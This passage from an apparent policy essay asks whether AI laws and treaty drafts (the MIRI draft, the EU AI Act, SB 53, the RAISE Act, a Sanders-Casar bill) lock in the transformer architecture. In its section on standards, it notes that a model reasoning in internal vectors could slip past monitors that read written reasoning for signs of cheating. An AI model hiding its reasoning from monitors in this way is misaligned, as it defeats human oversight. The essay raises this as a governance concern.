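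Both plans at least address this problem, unlike most pause proposals in 2023. The MIRI draft restricts chip research and lets governments cap the number of AI chips made each year. Plan A calls for building many more chips but keeping them in monitored data centres, and the two governments decide together how quickly to raise the limit on what AIs can do.

### One safer design under each plan

Suppose a university team invents an architecture whose internal steps people can read, and which needs as much compute as a transformer to reach the same ability. The plans would treat it as follows:

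| Step | MIRI draft | Plan A, before the mid-2030s pause | Variant with fewer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent it | Legal unless officials classify the work as banned | Open to anyone, but the two governments could forbid an algorithm | Open to anyone |
| Test a small version | No approval needed below 10²² operations | Anyone could rent computing power | Possible, but chips are scarce |
| Test a large version | Up to 10²⁴ operations if the method is on the list and both governments' inspectors agree | Allowed in monitored data centres, below the shared ceiling on abilities | Depends on the supply of chips |
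| Put it into wide use | Apparently allowed for a legally trained model, after any tests officials require | Allowed once the model is on an approved list | Not worked out |

Under the MIRI draft, the team would have little trouble until it wanted to train a model with more than about 9 billion parameters. It would then need the technical body to add the architecture to the list without either government objecting. Either might object for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a suspicion that the other had a head start with the design. Even with permission, the model would have to compete with older ones trained with much more compute. Customers would have little reason to switch unless governments required it or paid them.

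The team would have a better chance under Plan A, because it could test the design alongside the leading companies and publish the results. Regulators in either country could then use those results to argue for switching to the design. The main obstacle might be indifference, because no company could profit much from owning the design. Public money for large trials would solve most of that problem.

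The answers change if the architecture is also more efficient. The MIRI draft might ban the work, in which case the team could not legally publish it. Under Plan A, the forecasters expect the two governments to face this kind of decision about an architecture that learns from less data and is also easier to interpret. Approval would bring a safer design into use but also give a better method to any secret project. The variant would put up the fewest barriers, and the design might spread simply because it costs less.

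If the architecture instead needed ten times as much compute, the largest version allowed under the MIRI draft would be about as capable as a transformer trained on 10²³ operations, which is less than GPT-3 used. Plan A could provide enough compute for a much larger version during its build-up, but the chip-limited variant probably could not unless governments reserved compute for the architecture.

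MIRI's draft could allow such designs and still keep its main limits. The technical body could publish a standard for adding a method to the list, set a deadline for each decision, and reserve some large, supervised training runs for architectures that seem likely to be easier to understand or control. Someone would still have to decide how much extra ability to tolerate in a safer model.

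## What AI laws and bills do to the choice of design

The MIRI draft would have officials approve training methods, including architectures, from a list. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States contain no such list. Developers covered by the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act can use any architecture. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is much stricter, but it doesn't name an architecture either. All four can still favour some designs over others through their rules on which models are covered and what happens to models already in use.

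| | What triggers the main rules | Models already released | Who can update the rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply | The Commission can change the threshold | In force |
| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | New reports only for new or substantially modified models | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency | In force since January 2026 |
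| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | New York's financial regulator can add rules | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training on 10²⁵ operations or more, or any of six listed traits | Banned if they show a listed trait | A new federal department | Not passed |

### The laws already passed

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, including its architecture, but developers do not need the Commission's approval for the architecture they choose. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model trained with less compute if it is unusually capable or widely used.

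The two state laws mostly require developers to publish information. A large developer must explain how it decides when a risk counts as catastrophic, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A company with an unfamiliar architecture can therefore write a safety plan that suits that architecture.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, define a large developer by its revenue instead of its computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align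 More Closely with California* explains. This helps newcomers, because a start-up with little revenue could train a very large model of an unusual design without taking on the heaviest duties, though it would still have to publish basic information about the model.

None of these three laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The AI Act also exempts most research and development done before a model goes on the market. The second premise of the lock-in argument, that a restriction stops the designs that might replace the current one, is therefore false for existing laws. They can influence the choice of architecture only by making some designs a little more expensive than others.

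### A bill that bans traits

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

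The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait. These traits include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, modify its own functions, or automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research. Since nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' present models.

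If that reading is right, the bill would do the opposite of grandfathering. The most capable transformers would have to be withdrawn, and the incumbent design would remain in use only in models that show none of the traits. The bill might be bad policy for other reasons, but it doesn't fit the lock-in argument well, because that argument depends on the incumbent staying in use while its rivals are shut out.

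A developer could also train a new architecture with nearly twice the compute used for gpt-oss-120B, or ten times the upper limit in the MIRI draft, without triggering the pause. The traits would be a bigger obstacle for some designs. A model that keeps learning while people use it might count as modifying its own functions, while an ordinary transformer with fixed weights might not. Read literally, the bill could also ban the proposed Scientist AI, which has no goals of its own and which its inventors chose for safety, because one of its intended uses is to help people build more capable AI safely.

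The pause has no end date, and its length would depend on how quickly a new department could hire staff and write rules. The nuclear example suggests the pause could be long, since the NRC took about seven years to bring in its technology-neutral licensing rules even though it already had decades of experience and thousands of staff. A new AI department would learn mainly from the models that existed when the pause began, so its rules could fit the transformer better than other architectures.

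The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the bill, has long argued that language models need to be combined with other kinds of AI. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes a permanent ban but thinks a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for several years. His view of language models gives him more reason than most people to fear that a pause would preserve the wrong architecture, yet he finds the permanent ban much harder to accept.

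The bill has little chance of passing soon. Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Republicans who control Congress have struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Unless the bill becomes law, it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has suggested that the next Congress start with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI.

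That narrower ban could matter a good deal for new designs. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models have recently been improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A ban on such help would slow both improvements to the transformer and the search for alternatives. The transformer would keep its lead in the meantime, but that lead would grow more slowly.

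### What a compute threshold rewards

A compute threshold applies to every architecture in the same way, but it gives developers a reason to stay below it. They can do so with a design that learns more from each operation, or with one that uses less compute in training and more when the model runs.

Suppose a developer can build either of two equally capable models. Design A takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and 10¹⁵ operations to produce an answer. Design B takes 0.8 × 10²⁶ to train and 2 × 10¹⁵ for each answer. B saves 4 × 10²⁵ operations in training but uses 10¹⁵ more for each answer, so it needs less total compute until it has given 40 billion answers.

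Suppose a law applies above 10²⁶ operations, and complying with it costs $7 million. That money would buy about 10²⁵ operations at the rental price used earlier to estimate the cost of gpt-oss-120B. B would then be cheaper until it had given 50 billion answers. If the law instead banned training above the threshold, the developer would have to choose B, however many answers it expected to sell.

| Expected number of answers | Cheaper design with no law | Cheaper design with $7 million compliance cost | Design allowed under a ban |
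|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | B | B | B |
| 45 billion | A | B | B |
| 60 billion | A | A | B |

The compliance cost changes the choice of design only in a narrow range of cases, roughly as one would expect from transparency laws like California's. A ban would change it much more often.

In this example the threshold favors whichever design needs less training compute. If A is an ordinary transformer and B is something new, the law pushes the developer away from the ordinary transformer. But B could also be a smaller transformer that reasons for longer before it answers. It could do that reasoning in written words or in extra loops through its layers, and the threshold doesn't distinguish between the two, although written reasoning is much easier for people to monitor.

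The rules disadvantage designs that use a lot of training compute for a purpose other than greater ability. The weight-sparse version of GPT-3 that Gao and colleagues would like to study might take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based on their estimates of the compute that sparse training needs. That would put it above the AI Act's threshold, even though GPT-3 used about one thirty-third of that amount and would be a weak model today. The Act partly remedies this, since a developer can try to show that its model lacks the abilities that make large models dangerous. The American bill's pause would apply to the sparse model however weak it was, at least according to the published summary of the bill's rules.

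Thresholds also go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. The final training run of the underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have had to pass another bill to cover models like R1.

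This kind of ageing tends to help new designs. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations today. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, an equally capable model would need less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The older model would remain above the threshold, while the new one would fall below it. But a regulator who cares about what models can do would find it increasingly hard to tell which ones to watch.

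### New models and new versions of old ones

The AI Act gives developers who put a model on the market before August 2025 two years to meet rules that applied to newer models immediately. This temporary exemption is much less likely to preserve an old design than the exemption for American coal plants was, because it ends on a fixed date and most AI companies will have replaced their older models by then.

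The treatment of modified models may matter more. Winter and Bullock point out that the Act regulates models instead of the companies that make them, and that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as new. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company adapting somebody else's model should normally take on the duties of a model developer only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

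Suppose a company has enough compute for 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If it uses them to train a new architecture, it will probably have built a general-purpose model of its own, and must then write the documentation, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy before selling the model in Europe. If it uses them to adapt an existing transformer that took 10²⁵ operations to train, it stays below one-third of the original training compute and doesn't take on those duties.

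The difference makes sense because someone has already documented the original model. It still gives the company a small incentive to build on an existing model, much as an amended type certificate did for Boeing. The incentive is small because these duties cost little compared with training, and developers who publish a model openly are exempt from some of them. It would become much stronger if lawmakers later required expensive tests or a licence for every model that meets the same definition of a new model.

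### Standards and required tests

Technical standards can favour a design even if the law behind them does not. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art. For now, developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. European standards bodies may later replace the code with formal standards, and developers who meet those will be presumed to have met the legal duties the standards cover. A developer who follows neither the code nor the standards has to convince the Commission that its alternative is adequate.

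This is similar to a sodium-reactor company asking the NRC for exemptions from rules about water. A test can suit one design badly without anyone intending it, because test writers start with the models they know, most of which write text one token at a time.

For example, a test might have a monitor read a model's written reasoning and count the signs of cheating. A model that did most of its reasoning in internal numbers could pass because there was little to read. If the standard instead failed any model with long stretches of unreadable calculation, it might reject DiffusionGemma, whose hidden vectors turned out to be largely readable. A test that gives a model tools and a long task would reveal little about a system like Scientist AI.

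A test that fits a new design poorly may be too strict, which contributes to lock-in, or too lenient, which lets an unsafe design replace a safer one. Critics of regulation usually worry about tests that are too strict, but with latent reasoning, tests that are too lenient are at least as serious a problem.

The Code of Practice may also favor familiar designs. Developers must normally have outside experts evaluate a powerful model, but they can skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. That saves time on minor updates. A company would find it harder to make this case for an architecture that works very differently, even if the new model were safer, because there would be less reason to expect the old results to carry over. The 737 MAX investigations suggest that this extra caution about new designs is probably justified.

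Regulators can reduce the bias by testing what a model does, where possible. For instance, they could measure how often it helps volunteers complete a dangerous task, without specifying how it should reason. Such tests work less well for hidden intentions, where a safer design may help mainly by letting people inspect its internal steps. To cover hidden intentions, a standard would need to accept several kinds of evidence, and regulators would need staff who could judge them.

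California and New York avoid most of this problem by letting each company describe its own tests. This accommodates new designs, but it also lets companies choose easy tests. Winter and Bullock observe that such laws essentially require frontier companies to produce documents like those they were already publishing voluntarily.

### Regulating early or late

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid detailed rules for now and prepare to write good ones later. They argue that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", so a government that commits to the wrong approach may find it hard to change it. They also think it is unsafe to wait until a danger is obvious, because hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models and share information takes years. They want governments to build that capacity first and spend almost any amount of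 public money on it.

Winter and Bullock would start with requirements that cost companies little, such as reporting to the government, protecting whistleblowers and having outside auditors check safety plans. Governments would also expand their own testing of models and pay enough to recruit people from AI companies. When lawmakers do write rules, Winter and Bullock want an agency to define which models the rules cover, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a law.

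Their example of a premature law is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to control home taping. It required digital audio recorders to include a particular system to limit copying. Personal computers mostly fell outside its definitions, and within a few years people were using them to copy music instead. The law failed, but it didn't lock in the recorders it regulated. It burdened them while a different technology took over, and a compute threshold might do the same to large transformers.

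New York's experience is mixed evidence that AI laws are hard to change once passed. Lawmakers substantially rewrote the RAISE Act within about three months of its signing, long before it was due to take effect, but they did it largely by copying California's law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the two laws as closely aligned, with a few important differences. Companies like this because they can comply with both in much the same way. Each further state that copies the text will give them another reason to resist changes to it, so legal rules can also have increasing returns.

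New York left itself a way to adapt by giving its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, but not the basic decision to regulate models instead of companies. Winter and Bullock admit that delegation gives power to officials who are less accountable to voters than legislators are. It also makes rules easier to tighten, which would not reassure a company considering investing in a new design.

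A supporter of early restrictions can reply that markets also lock in designs. Scholars call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. A new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to predict. By the time the harms are clear, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. The light-water reactor is an example. American utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors before the AEC adopted general safety criteria for their design in 1971, and regulators then had to work with the design the industry had chosen.

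For AI, the reply is stronger for chips than for architectures. Architectures have changed quickly, so a government that waits two years will probably still have a choice of designs, but it may have fewer kinds of chip to choose from. Winter and Bullock's main proposals would do little about this, because they include better information and better regulators but no money for testing alternative architectures or hardware.

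Latent reasoning is probably the best argument for regulating sooner. If OpenAI's competitors copy Astra's loops and extend them, companies may soon have products and training methods that depend on reasoning nobody can read. A regulator who waited until then would have to ask the whole industry to accept less efficient models. But banning loops today could also rule out designs that turn out to be easy to monitor.

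Winter and Bullock mention a kind of rule that might help, the if-then commitment, which takes effect only when a specified condition is met. A government could decide now that developers must add safeguards or delay release if monitors become much worse at detecting misbehaviour in their models. The rule would apply to any architecture and would allow a looped model that people could still monitor. But it would depend on a reliable way to measure monitorability, which researchers don't yet have.
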